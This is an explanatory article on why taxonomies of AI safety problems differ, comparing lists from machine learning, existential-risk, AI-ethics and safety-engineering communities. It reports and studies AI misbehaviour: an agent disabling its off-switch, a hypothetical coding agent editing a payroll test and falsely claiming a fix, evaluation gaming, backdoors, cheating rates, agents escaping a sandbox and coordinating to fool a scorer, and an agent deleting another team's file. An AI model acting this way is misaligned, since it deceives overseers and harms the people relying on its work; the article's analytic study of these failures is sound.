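# Why taxonomies of AI safety problems differ

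## What the taxonomies are and how they divide problems

A taxonomy of AI safety problems sorts the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm into categories. Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of them. In 2024, Slattery and colleagues collected 777 risks from 43 existing taxonomies in a living database called the AI Risk Repository, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI.

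Taxonomies of AI safety problems use different categories. A 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, set out in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), has six main groups. It has headings for toxic language and misinformation but none for AI systems that escape human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses four headings. One is "rogue AIs", according to the summary in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), and none is for toxic language. The two teams may disagree about what is dangerous, or they may have sorted an overlapping set of problems by different features, in which case there is little to argue about. Much of the difficulty in reading this literature is working out which has happened.

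### Terms

A taxonomy is meant to cover a whole subject, and it is built on one or more principles of division, which are features to sort by, such as cause or kind of harm. A problem list is a selection of problems thought to deserve research, with no claim about the rest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presents five problems and does not try to be complete, though it does sort them by a principle, namely where in the making of a system things went wrong.

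Harm is the damage itself, such as an injury, a lost job or a wrongful arrest. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a hospital ward with no nurse on duty. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Britain's product-safety regulator, OPSS, similarly bases risk on the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. Electropedia adds that the French *risque* can also mean the source of the harm, which in English is a "hazard". Writers on AI tend to use "risk" in the French way, and a "risk taxonomy" may include causes, hazards and harms. *AgentDoG* (2026), which proposes a monitor for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own), criticizes earlier taxonomies in its area for mixing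 up where a risk comes from, how the agent misbehaves and what damage follows.

A threat model is an account of what could cause harm, by what route and with what abilities. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that in security research the term refers to an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) uses it more broadly, for any class of bad outcomes with a common source that people could act on, whether or not there is an attacker.

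### Who draws up the lists

Safety engineers study engineered systems of every kind and the settings in which people build and run them. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it, they find the cases in which using a system leads to a bad outcome, estimate how likely each case is, then recommend ways to reduce the total risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), a guide for people who write safety standards, covers harm to people, property and the environment over a product's whole life. For a long time this community had little to do with machine learning. Amodei and colleagues admired its formal verification of the American aircraft collision avoidance system, a mathematical proof that the system behaves as specified, but noted in 2016 that such proofs were often infeasible for modern learning systems. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues based a "sociotechnical" approach to AI on system safety,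 the discipline that manages hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisations. Their approach treats the technology and the institutions around it as a single system.

Machine-learning researchers usually start from training. A designer writes down an objective, an algorithm adjusts a model until it scores well on that objective, and a fault arises somewhere in the process. Amodei and colleagues, then at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and they thought that talk of superintelligent machines could lead to needless speculation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) organizes its agenda around one proposed remedy, learning the objective from human feedback. Google DeepMind published a broader scheme in 2025 with four areas of risk. *AgentDoG* also comes from this community.

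An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Jha and colleagues trace the worry that AI might pose such a risk to Alan Turing in 1951, and its modern form to writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom in the 2000s and 2010s. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give the core of the argument. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system more intelligent than people, with a goal that differs from theirs, would have an incentive to take resources people are using and to resist attempts to correct it. Soares and Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor et al. (2016). Turchin and Denkenberger (2018)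 classified global catastrophes connected with AI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined how each of twenty-nine research directions might help prevent extinction.

The AI ethics community, whose two main conferences date from 2018, centres on fairness, accountability and transparency. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the field as drawing on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When an AI system fails, a safety researcher often looks for a badly specified objective, whereas an ethics researcher looks for old inequities that the system has absorbed and now repeats on a larger scale. The field therefore recommends participatory design, institutional oversight and regulation as well as better code. *Bridging the Gap in the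 Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision were topics almost exclusive to this community.

Governments now sponsor lists as well. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organisations helped fill its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

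These borders are rough. Roytburg and Miller count machine-learning safety and existential risk as a single community, "AI safety", as do Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. Roytburg and Miller also treat *Concrete Problems* as the document that turned the philosophers' worries into a technical programme. A document is also hard to place from its text alone. Critch and Krueger reviewed five earlier agendas and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them, not even in the two from MIRI.

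### One failure, sorted five ways

Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent in charge of its surgical bookings and scores it on the average number of days that patients wait. The agent cancels the bookings of patients who raise the average, including people with several illnesses, people who need an interpreter, and people whose operations take a whole morning. Cancelled patients no longer count towards the average, so the score improves every week. The managers are delighted with the results until a man whose operation was cancelled arrives in the emergency department with a failing heart valve.

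Classified by cause, this is an unintended harm that began with a badly chosen target. The causal half of the AI Risk Repository classifies harms by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were caused on purpose, and whether they were caused before or after deployment. The first and third are open to argument here, because the managers made their mistake before deployment and the agent acted on it afterwards.

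The mechanism is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A taxonomy of harms would instead classify the case as physical injury or, if patients who need interpreters lost more appointments than others, as discrimination. A taxonomy organized by when harms arise would place it among those possible with technology hospitals can already buy, and a list of dangers from future systems might omit it.

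Problems can also be grouped by remedy. The hospital could rewrite the target, have a clerk approve every cancellation, audit cancellations by patient group, or let patients appeal. Researchers in a different field would work on each remedy, and each field's list of problems would describe the whole case in terms of its own remedy.

All five descriptions are true of the same event. *AgentDoG* in fact uses three at once, and gives every failure a risk source, a failure mode and a real-world harm. Most authors choose one or two principles and leave the others out. Thirteen documents show the spread:

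| Year | Authors | Community | Principle of division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | Existential risk | Challenge in designing a safe agent |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Machine learning | Stage at which the fault arises |
| 2016 | Taylor et al. | Existential risk | Remedy: a better objective, or tolerance of a poor one |
| 2018 | Leike and colleagues | Machine learning | Remedy: one method and its obstacles |
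| 2018 | Turchin and Denkenberger | Existential risk | Level of AI, and whose agency is at work |
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger | Existential risk | Number of people and AI systems, and the human task |
| 2022 | Weidinger and colleagues | AI ethics | Kind of harm |
| 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Existential risk | Cause |
| 2023 | Weidinger and colleagues | AI ethics, safety engineering | Kind of harm |
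| 2024 | Slattery and colleagues | Mixed | Cause and, separately, domain |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Machine learning | Cause |
| 2026 | International AI Safety Report | Governments and mixed experts | Cause |
| 2026 | *AgentDoG* | Machine learning | Source, failure mode and harm |

The taxonomies probably differ partly because they serve different purposes. Someone proposing a research programme has good reason to sort problems by remedy, while a government deciding whom to regulate has good reason to sort them by cause.

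### Telling sorting from disagreement

MIRI's two research agendas are a fairly clear example of lists that differ without a disagreement behind them. The older agenda lists theoretical puzzles about idealised reasoning, and the newer one, by Taylor et al., lists eight research areas for learning systems. When MIRI announced the newer agenda in July 2016, it said it would split its time about equally between the two (*New paper*, 2016). It also retitled the older agenda so that readers could tell them apart (update to *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). An organisation that works on both agendas is unlikely to think that either one misdescribes the danger.

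When two lists come from different people, a reader can try to translate between them by taking an item from one and looking for a place for it in the other. If it fits without either author having to withdraw a claim, the lists differ only in how they sort that item. If it does not fit, the authors disagree about some claim. They may hold different beliefs about the world, which evidence could in principle settle. They may agree about what is likely to happen but rank the harms differently, which is a disagreement about values. Or they may agree on both and disagree about method, meaning what kind of work would reveal or reduce the problem.

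People could disagree about fact, value or method in the hospital case. One investigator might blame the target, while another says the hospital had too few surgeons and any target would have squeezed out the expensive patients. That is a dispute about fact, and the hospital could test it by changing the target and seeing who gets an operation. Suppose instead that the agent cut the wait by ten days for nine thousand people and seriously harmed forty. Whether that trade is acceptable is a question of value, and more data on waiting times will not answer it. Two people who agree it was unacceptable may still disagree about method, if one wants to test the next agent on simulated patients before launch and the other wants to spend a month with the booking clerks.

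Conflicting advice is a better sign of real disagreement than conflicting headings. Jha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers who worry about the social effects of present models may want to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence, because it spreads misinformation. Researchers who worry that an AI system might one day seize control may object that the same work makes models more competent. A model with more knowledge of its own situation could deceive its overseers more effectively, unless the improvement comes with specific countermeasures. Relabelling the problems would not settle this dispute, because its seriousness depends on the empirical question of whether work on hallucination really does give a model that kind of knowledge.

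Jha and colleagues attribute such tensions to differences in threat models and in values, and they ask researchers to be open about disputes over method as well. Their explanation fits the three kinds of claim above, but the kinds are still hard to separate in practice, so the reasons authors give for their categories matter more than the categories themselves. For example, someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely within ten years could write the same list as someone who thinks it unlikely but gives enormous weight to future generations.

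Translation between taxonomies has limits. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* matches concepts from fourteen sources but warns that the matched ideas are related, not identical. The items also differ in type, since some are steps in an argument and others are entries in a list of problems. A step in an argument makes a claim, while an entry in a list may assert only that a topic is worth studying, so a reader who compares the two can easily see a contradiction that isn't there.

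### What a gap in a list shows

The most common mistake in comparing lists is to read a missing item as a dismissal. Amodei and colleagues leave privacy and fairness out of their five problems, but they say in their introduction that they strongly support work on both. Near the end, they name these topics again, along with security, abuse, transparency and policy, as urgent and promising. Critch and Krueger leave out most present-day social harms and even some very large ones, such as weapons that AI might help people invent. They write in their preface that leaving these out is "in no way intended as an appraisal of their importance". They wanted to focus on a single, concrete outcome that nearly everyone would agree to avoid.

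Soares and Fallenstein state their rules for selecting topics, which makes them harder to discount than a disclaimer. A topic had to be tractable, meaning that researchers could make progress on it immediately, and it had to be uncrowded. It also had to help with building safe systems in particular, not just intelligent ones, and be work that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system later. They call program verification, the use of mathematics to prove that software does what it should, absolutely crucial, but they omit it mainly because a lively community already studies it.

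Silence about a neighbouring field is also too common to be much evidence of contempt for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, and 95.4 per cent were classed as disengaged, meaning that they neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor connected its concerns to their own. Suppose that half of these papers were written by people who look down on the other field and, to make silence as informative as possible, that all of those papers are silent about it. Then about 91 per cent of the other half must be silent too, so learning that a particular paper is silent should raise a reader's suspicion of contempt only from 50 per cent to about 52 per cent. An agenda for a whole field has more reason than an ordinary paper to mention its neighbours, so an omission there is somewhat stronger evidence.

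Agreement between lists also calls for caution, because when an item appears in four lists, the later authors may have taken it from the first. Leike and colleagues, for example, say they build on the taxonomies and problem definitions of many earlier authors, including Soares and Fallenstein, Amodei and colleagues, and Taylor and colleagues.

If a topic meets all of an author's stated criteria for inclusion but is still missing, the author either overlooked it or considers it unimportant. For the same reason, a gap in a document that claims to cover everything is stronger evidence than a gap in a selection. Spending and hiring are even better evidence of priorities. A funder that professes equal concern for discrimination and extinction but gives nearly all its grants to one of them shows which it prioritizes. A laboratory that lists a danger but hires nobody to work on it likewise shows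 that the danger is a low priority.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the manifest concept of AI safety, which researchers believe they use, from the operative concept, which actually governs how they apply the term. They argue that many researchers profess a broad concern with harm but work with a narrower idea in practice. Where the boundary is drawn affects who collaborates with whom and which experts policymakers listen to. However, most of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence consists of definitions and mission statements, which are things people have written about themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not try to measure the divisions in institutions and incentives from their collection of papers. They say this would take fieldwork by anthropologists and sociologists.

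## Failures in training

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) set the pattern for machine-learning lists by dividing problems according to where the making of a system went wrong. Later lists are easiest to read as revisions of it. The paper is about accidents, meaning cases where a designer wanted a system to do some task and the finished system did something harmful that nobody expected. Most of its examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more of a numerical reward. The designer supplies the objective function, the formula that sets how much reward each outcome earns.

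### Three places to go wrong

The designer can write the wrong formula. Better learning doesn't help then, because even a perfect learner with unlimited data would pursue the wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues put two of their five problems in this category, and they illustrate all five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the formula covers only the cleaning, the robot may cause a negative side effect, such as knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If the formula rewards the robot for seeing no mess, the robot may switch off its own camera, which is reward hacking.

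Alternatively, the designer knows what good work looks like but cannot check for it often. The robot ought to throw away sweet wrappers and put mobile phones aside. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would settle the doubtful cases, but they would not put up with being asked all day. So the robot has to learn from signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues call this scalable oversight.

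A system can also have the right objective but learn poorly, because the data were thin or badly chosen or because the model was too simple. Safe exploration is a problem of this kind. A learning agent has to try things, and a robot that experiments with mopping techniques might push a wet mop into an electrical socket. The fifth problem, distributional shift, is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. A robot trained in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Machine-learning systems are often as confident in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones, so these errors can happen without warning.

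These groups overlap. Amodei and colleagues point out that limited oversight makes side effects and reward hacking worse, since a quick check may leave out a penalty that a thorough one would include. If a system breaks a vase because its designer forgot about vases, the problem is a wrong objective, but it is an oversight problem if the designer remembered them and could not arrange for anyone to check.

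Amodei and colleagues argue that bad formulas have general causes, so hiring better designers would not be enough to prevent them. An agent can usually confirm its success only through imperfect sensors. A measure that tracks the goal under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once an agent tries to maximise it. For instance, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may be a fair guide to how much it cleans, until the robot is rewarded for using bleach and pours it down the drain. The reward is also always computed somewhere, in a sensor or a chip, so a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with the computation.

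Side effects are also hard to forbid. One could penalise the robot by the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room and its starting state, but then the robot would have a reason to stop anybody else from changing the room. A better baseline is the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway across the room with a heavy box. Another proposal limits how much influence an agent could have, measured by how much information its choice of actions carries about the future, but this measure counts a button that cuts the power to a million houses as only a single bit.

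The standard correction for distributional shift estimates performance in the new setting by weighting each training example *x* by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀ is the training distribution and *p*\* is the distribution in the new setting. This assumes that the right answer for any given input is the same in both, which nobody can test without labelled data from the new setting. The estimate can also be unstable. If pets appear in one training scene in a thousand but one office scene in ten, each training scene with a pet counts a hundredfold, and a few odd examples can swing the whole estimate.

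Amodei and colleagues kept to cleaning robots partly because critics had complained that talk of superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals lacked precision. This choice of method did not imply that the larger danger was unreal. They expected the same problems to matter more as systems became more capable and autonomous, and hoped the work would help against both short-term and long-term risks. They also credited MIRI with earlier work on some of the same issues, at "a more philosophical level".

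### Two reward functions

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the list into a set of tests. A gridworld is a small board, here at most ten cells by ten, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each board has two scoring rules. The agent learns from the reward function, *R*, but never sees the performance function, *R*\*, which measures what the researchers want. A failure is a robustness problem if the two rules are identical and a specification problem if they differ.

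One of the boards illustrates the gap. The agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. A cell on the way stops it half the time, and a stopped agent stays there losing points until the episode ends at step 100. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the detour to the button adds four. The direct route earns 40 points half the time and loses 100 the other half, for an average of −30. The detour earns 36 every time. An agent that maximises *R* will therefore learn to disable its off-switch. The researchers want an agent that neither seeks interruption nor avoids it.

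Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both collected the visible reward quite well. Both did badly by the hidden measure on the specification boards, as the researchers expected, because neither algorithm had any way to infer the hidden rule. The researchers accept that the test may seem unfair to the agent, but they argue that real safety-critical situations will be unfair in the same way, and that an agent can in principle do the right thing despite a faulty reward.

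Four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) reappear among the eight in "AI Safety Gridworlds". The fifth, scalable oversight, is missing, as is interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), because both were hard to build on a grid. The new problems are interruption, agents that behave differently when a supervisor is absent, agents that can modify themselves, and adversaries. Leike and colleagues chose the gridworld problems with very powerful future systems in mind, a framing that Amodei and colleagues had avoided, but the two lists are still similar.

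This definition is more precise than a division by stages, but it works only where somebody has written down *R*\*. Nobody has done that outside toy worlds, so people who agree about everything they can observe may still classify a failure differently.

### Assurance, monitoring and the wider system

In 2018 Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind added a third heading, assurance. The programme of *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at the large machine-learning conference ICLR, is organised around their scheme. The programme defines specification as stating a system's purpose, robustness as making the system withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also used the three headings in a policy brief on AI safety.

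Adding assurance as a category changed the basis for classifying problems, though the change drew little attention. A wrong objective is a source of faults, while monitoring is a way of dealing with faults from any source. A badly specified system that nobody monitors therefore has both a specification problem and an assurance problem.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) goes further and names all four of its headings after tasks for researchers. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, and alignment means steering a system towards aims that are hard to put into a formula. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in the setting where a system runs, for example by finding and patching insecure code. The paper puts reward hacking under alignment and calls it "proxy gaming". Its machine learning example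 is a boat-racing agent that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

| Problem | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 scheme | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Wrong objective | Specification | Specification | Alignment |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Specification | Specification | Alignment |
| Scalable oversight | Costly evaluation | Left out | No heading | No heading |
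| Safe exploration | Poor learning | Robustness | Robustness | No heading |
| Distributional shift | Poor learning | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness |
| Interruption | Mentioned under side effects | Specification | Assurance | No heading |
| Fairness | Set aside | Not discussed | Specification | Alignment |
| Backdoors | No heading | No heading | No heading | Monitoring |

A change of opinion probably doesn't explain most of these moves, since John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2016 and 2021 papers. Some items also became part of others. Scalable oversight, for example, has no heading in the 2021 paper, but Hendrycks and colleagues suggest addressing proxy gaming with systems that verify statements people would take too long to check.

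Changes in the technology explain a good deal more. Amodei and colleagues wrote when attention was on agents that learned video games by trial and error, and they noted that some of their problems made sense only for such agents. The clearest case is safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing damage while it tries things out. By 2021 attention had moved to language models such as GPT-3, which acquire most of their abilities by predicting existing text and so take no actions that could do damage during that training. But much of that text comes from the open internet, where an attacker can plant examples that teach a model to misbehave on a chosen signal. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a backdoor and give the example of a face-recognition lock that opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Larger models also turned out to have abilities that their makers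 had not planned, such as the arithmetic that GPT-3 models learned without being explicitly taught. Finding out what a model can do became a safety problem, which it had hardly been for models that could only classify handwritten digits.

Other changes had practical causes. "AI Safety Gridworlds" dropped oversight because it did not fit the gridworld format, and the workshop admitted fairness and privacy because it wanted to bring several research areas together. Taxonomies also differ on what counts as a good safety topic. Amodei and colleagues noted that progress on oversight would probably make reinforcement learning more useful in general. A later rule against safety work that also raises capabilities would count this against oversight as a topic.

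### Lists of strategic behaviour

Language models have since become agents that write software and carry out long tasks, and reinforcement learning has returned as a way of training them. Newer lists sort by what the model does. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, a paper from Amazon, set out seven categories with twenty subcategories:

- reward hacking
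- deception
- evaluation gaming, meaning that a model manipulates its performance during safety tests
- subversion of control measures
- strategic sabotage of research
- influence operations
- manipulation of successor systems

Two of these risks, evaluation gaming and subversion of control, have earlier versions in the gridworlds, where one agent behaves only while its supervisor is present and another disables its off-switch. The explanation has changed, though. In 2017 the agent pressed the button that disabled its off-switch because the researchers had written a reward function that gave it more reward for doing so. Kumarage and colleagues describe their class of risks as behaviour by which models "serve their own objectives", and they attribute it to the combination of strong reasoning with complicated settings rather than mainly to the reward the designer wrote.

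Kumarage and colleagues also built a system that generates test scenarios for each category, and ran more than a thousand of them on eleven reasoning models with publicly available weights. The prompts never contain words such as "test", and a separate checklist covers the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. The share of risky behaviour ranged from 14.45 per cent for the best model to 72.72 per cent for the worst. Newer generations of some models did much better than older ones, but the researchers suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise a test and adapt to it. If so, evaluation gaming would lower the measured rates of all the other categories.

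### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking is the only item that has stayed on every list since 2016, and it is now common enough to measure in commercial products. Amodei and colleagues (2016) proposed "trip wires", weaknesses that a designer introduces on purpose and monitors, but warned that a capable agent might recognize and avoid them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a similar method to measure reward hacking. It plants detectable hacks in a well-known set of coding and command-line tasks, so that a program can count the cheating without relying on human inspectors or another language model, either of which may misjudge it.

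In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often twenty models cheated as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise.

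All twenty models faced the same tasks with the same loopholes, yet the worst cheated almost eighty times as often as the best. Loopholes therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and much of the rest presumably lies in how each company trained its model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking exercises in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The rates ran from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute also thought that cheating depended heavily on the particular training techniques, including alignment training, and not on ability alone.

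The two sets of figures measure slightly different things. The institute counted any attempt to reach the goal by leaving the scope of the task or breaking its rules, such as looking up the answer online. Gray Swan's category is also broader than the one from 2016. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking because the agent crossed a boundary it should have respected. Amodei and colleagues would more likely have called it a side effect, because the agent did free the space but destroyed another team's file in the process, like the vase in their example.

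### A coding agent that edits its own tests

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a payroll program that underpays night-shift workers. The company will accept the repair when all the automated tests pass. One test, which checks that the program pays time and a half for night shifts, fails. The agent leaves the program alone, changes the test to require time and a quarter, and reports that the problem is fixed.

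"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) classifies this kind of failure as reward hacking, one of the problems caused by a wrong objective. It could also be classified as a scalable oversight problem, because any programmer who read the change would have caught it, but the company relied on the tests to save programmers' time.

Under the gridworld definition, the type of failure depends on how the agent was trained, which the payroll company cannot see. The laboratory that trained it may have rewarded it for passing tests by any means. If so, the reward differed from what the laboratory wanted, and the failure is one of specification. But the laboratory may instead have penalised edits to tests, and the agent may have learned only to leave alone files in a folder named "tests". If the payroll company keeps its tests somewhere else, the reward was right but the conditions changed, and the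 same edited file is evidence of a robustness problem. Under the 2018 scheme, the same ambiguity remains, and there is also a failure of assurance because nobody was watching the agent.

Hendrycks and colleagues would put the edit under alignment, as proxy gaming, and the false report under monitoring, where they discuss honest outputs. Kumarage and colleagues would call the edit reward hacking, and the report deception if the model meant to mislead. Their term "evaluation gaming" probably doesn't apply, because they use it for safety tests. Gray Swan lists reward hacking under "loss of control", one of four catastrophic risks on its site, alongside chemical and biological weapons. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of 3,607 unverified user complaints, has separate labels for reward hacking (6.0 per cent of complaints), "metric spoofing"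 (2.4 per cent) and "test tampering" (1.2 per cent). A complaint can carry several labels, so reward hacking in the broad sense, which covers all three, accounts for between 6.0 and 9.7 per cent of the collection, depending on the overlap.

Most of these placements translate into one another without anybody having to take back a claim. Two do not translate so easily.

Gray Swan's heading implies that a doctored payroll test is part of the same progression as a system that escapes human control. Some evidence supports this. Faisal reports that Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board about ways to fool the automatic scorer.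 Someone who thought these cases were unrepresentative would have a factual reason to put the payroll agent in a different category.

The other disagreement is about what the agent is doing when it cheats. Amodei and colleagues held that, from the agent's point of view, a flaw in the reward is part of how the world works, and exploiting it is a strategy like any other. Kumarage and colleagues see a model that reasons its way towards aims of its own. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, offers some evidence against both accounts. The experiment let agents see a teammate's cheat and varied only the label on it. Nearly all copied a cheat marked as accepted, which either account would predict. But most also copied a cheat marked as rejected, and an agent that wanted only to have its work accepted, for whatever reason, should have been warier. Simple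 imitation seems at least as good an explanation as a plan. The UK institute likewise cautioned that cheating need not involve anything like a human intention to deceive.

### A sound designer and a faulty model

Calling a failure a fault in training assumes that the designer wanted something reasonable. Amodei and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of an accident. A program that tricks pensioners out of their savings, exactly as its makers intended, has no side effects, doesn't hack its reward and works reliably on people unlike those in its training data, so it has none of the problems on their list. They knew this and set "abuse" aside as a separate topic. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the companies that choose a system's goals may not be pursuing the public interest, and they include the detection of malicious users under monitoring. But most of their chapter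 on alignment covers the technical problems that would remain even if someone had chosen ideal goals.

The lists also assume that the fault is inside the model. CSET's brief explicitly excludes integrating an AI system into existing networks and training its operators. Raji and Dobbe addressed such omissions when they re-examined the 2016 list. Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledged problems outside the model by including systemic safety, but they mainly proposed more machine learning as the remedy.

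Vaid tested something close to this second assumption in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time once they had seen a teammate do it. When a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too. The effect carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty shared record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

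A laboratory that tested one of these agents alone would have found little wrong with it, and the company running the team can address the problem without more training by keeping rejected cheats out of the record that the other agents read. Still, a defender of the training lists may well be right that the readiness to copy cheats is a product of training, and that a better-trained model would ignore the other agents' cheats.

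## Hazards in the whole system

The training lists cover faults in the model or in the objective it was given. Safety engineers also consider the people who operate a machine, the managers who supervise them and the rules they all work under, and ask which states of the whole system can lead to harm.

### Reliability and safety

A system can cause harm, and so be unsafe, even if all its parts are reliable, meaning that they do what their specifications require. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes a spacecraft whose computer must switch off the thruster at touchdown, which it detects through a signal from the legs. When the legs unfold during the descent, the vibration sets off the signal, so the computer switches off the thruster in mid-air and the craft crashes. No part failed, since the sensor registered a jolt and the computer followed its rule. *STPA Primer* calls this a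 component interaction accident, as opposed to one in which a part fails.

A system can cause harm because it performs well. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of facial recognition used to persecute a minority. A more accurate system helps to persecute more people.

Dobbe also gives a case of safety without reliability. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, and the mistakes can be costly, but they rarely endanger anybody because live measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Reliability still matters, though, because the system tolerates unreliable forecasts by relying on good instruments and pilots.

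### Risk, uncertainty and four strategies

Kush Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) brought an engineering definition of safety to machine learning, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) develops it. Safety is defined as reducing both the risk of harm and epistemic uncertainty about it. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm, which an engineer can calculate when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities.

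Ordinary training reduces only the risk. It looks for the model *h* with the lowest average loss on *m* examples,

(1/*m*) Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ the right answer and *L* the penalty for a wrong one. The examples may come from different conditions than the model will meet, which is the distributional shift of the 2016 list. Even if they come from the right conditions, rare cases may be missing. The average is also no comfort to someone who relies on the model once. And *L* usually measures distance from the right answer, not injury.

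Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow four strategies from older branches of engineering:

| Strategy | Traditional example | Machine-learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | A model people can read, using only inputs that cause the outcome |
| Safety reserve | A structure that can bear more than its expected load | A limit on how badly the model can do in any plausible conditions |
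| Safe fail | A fuse, or a dead man's switch on a train | A model that declines doubtful cases and passes them to a person |
| Procedural safeguard | Audits, training, posted warnings | Software that guides its users, and open data for outside auditors |

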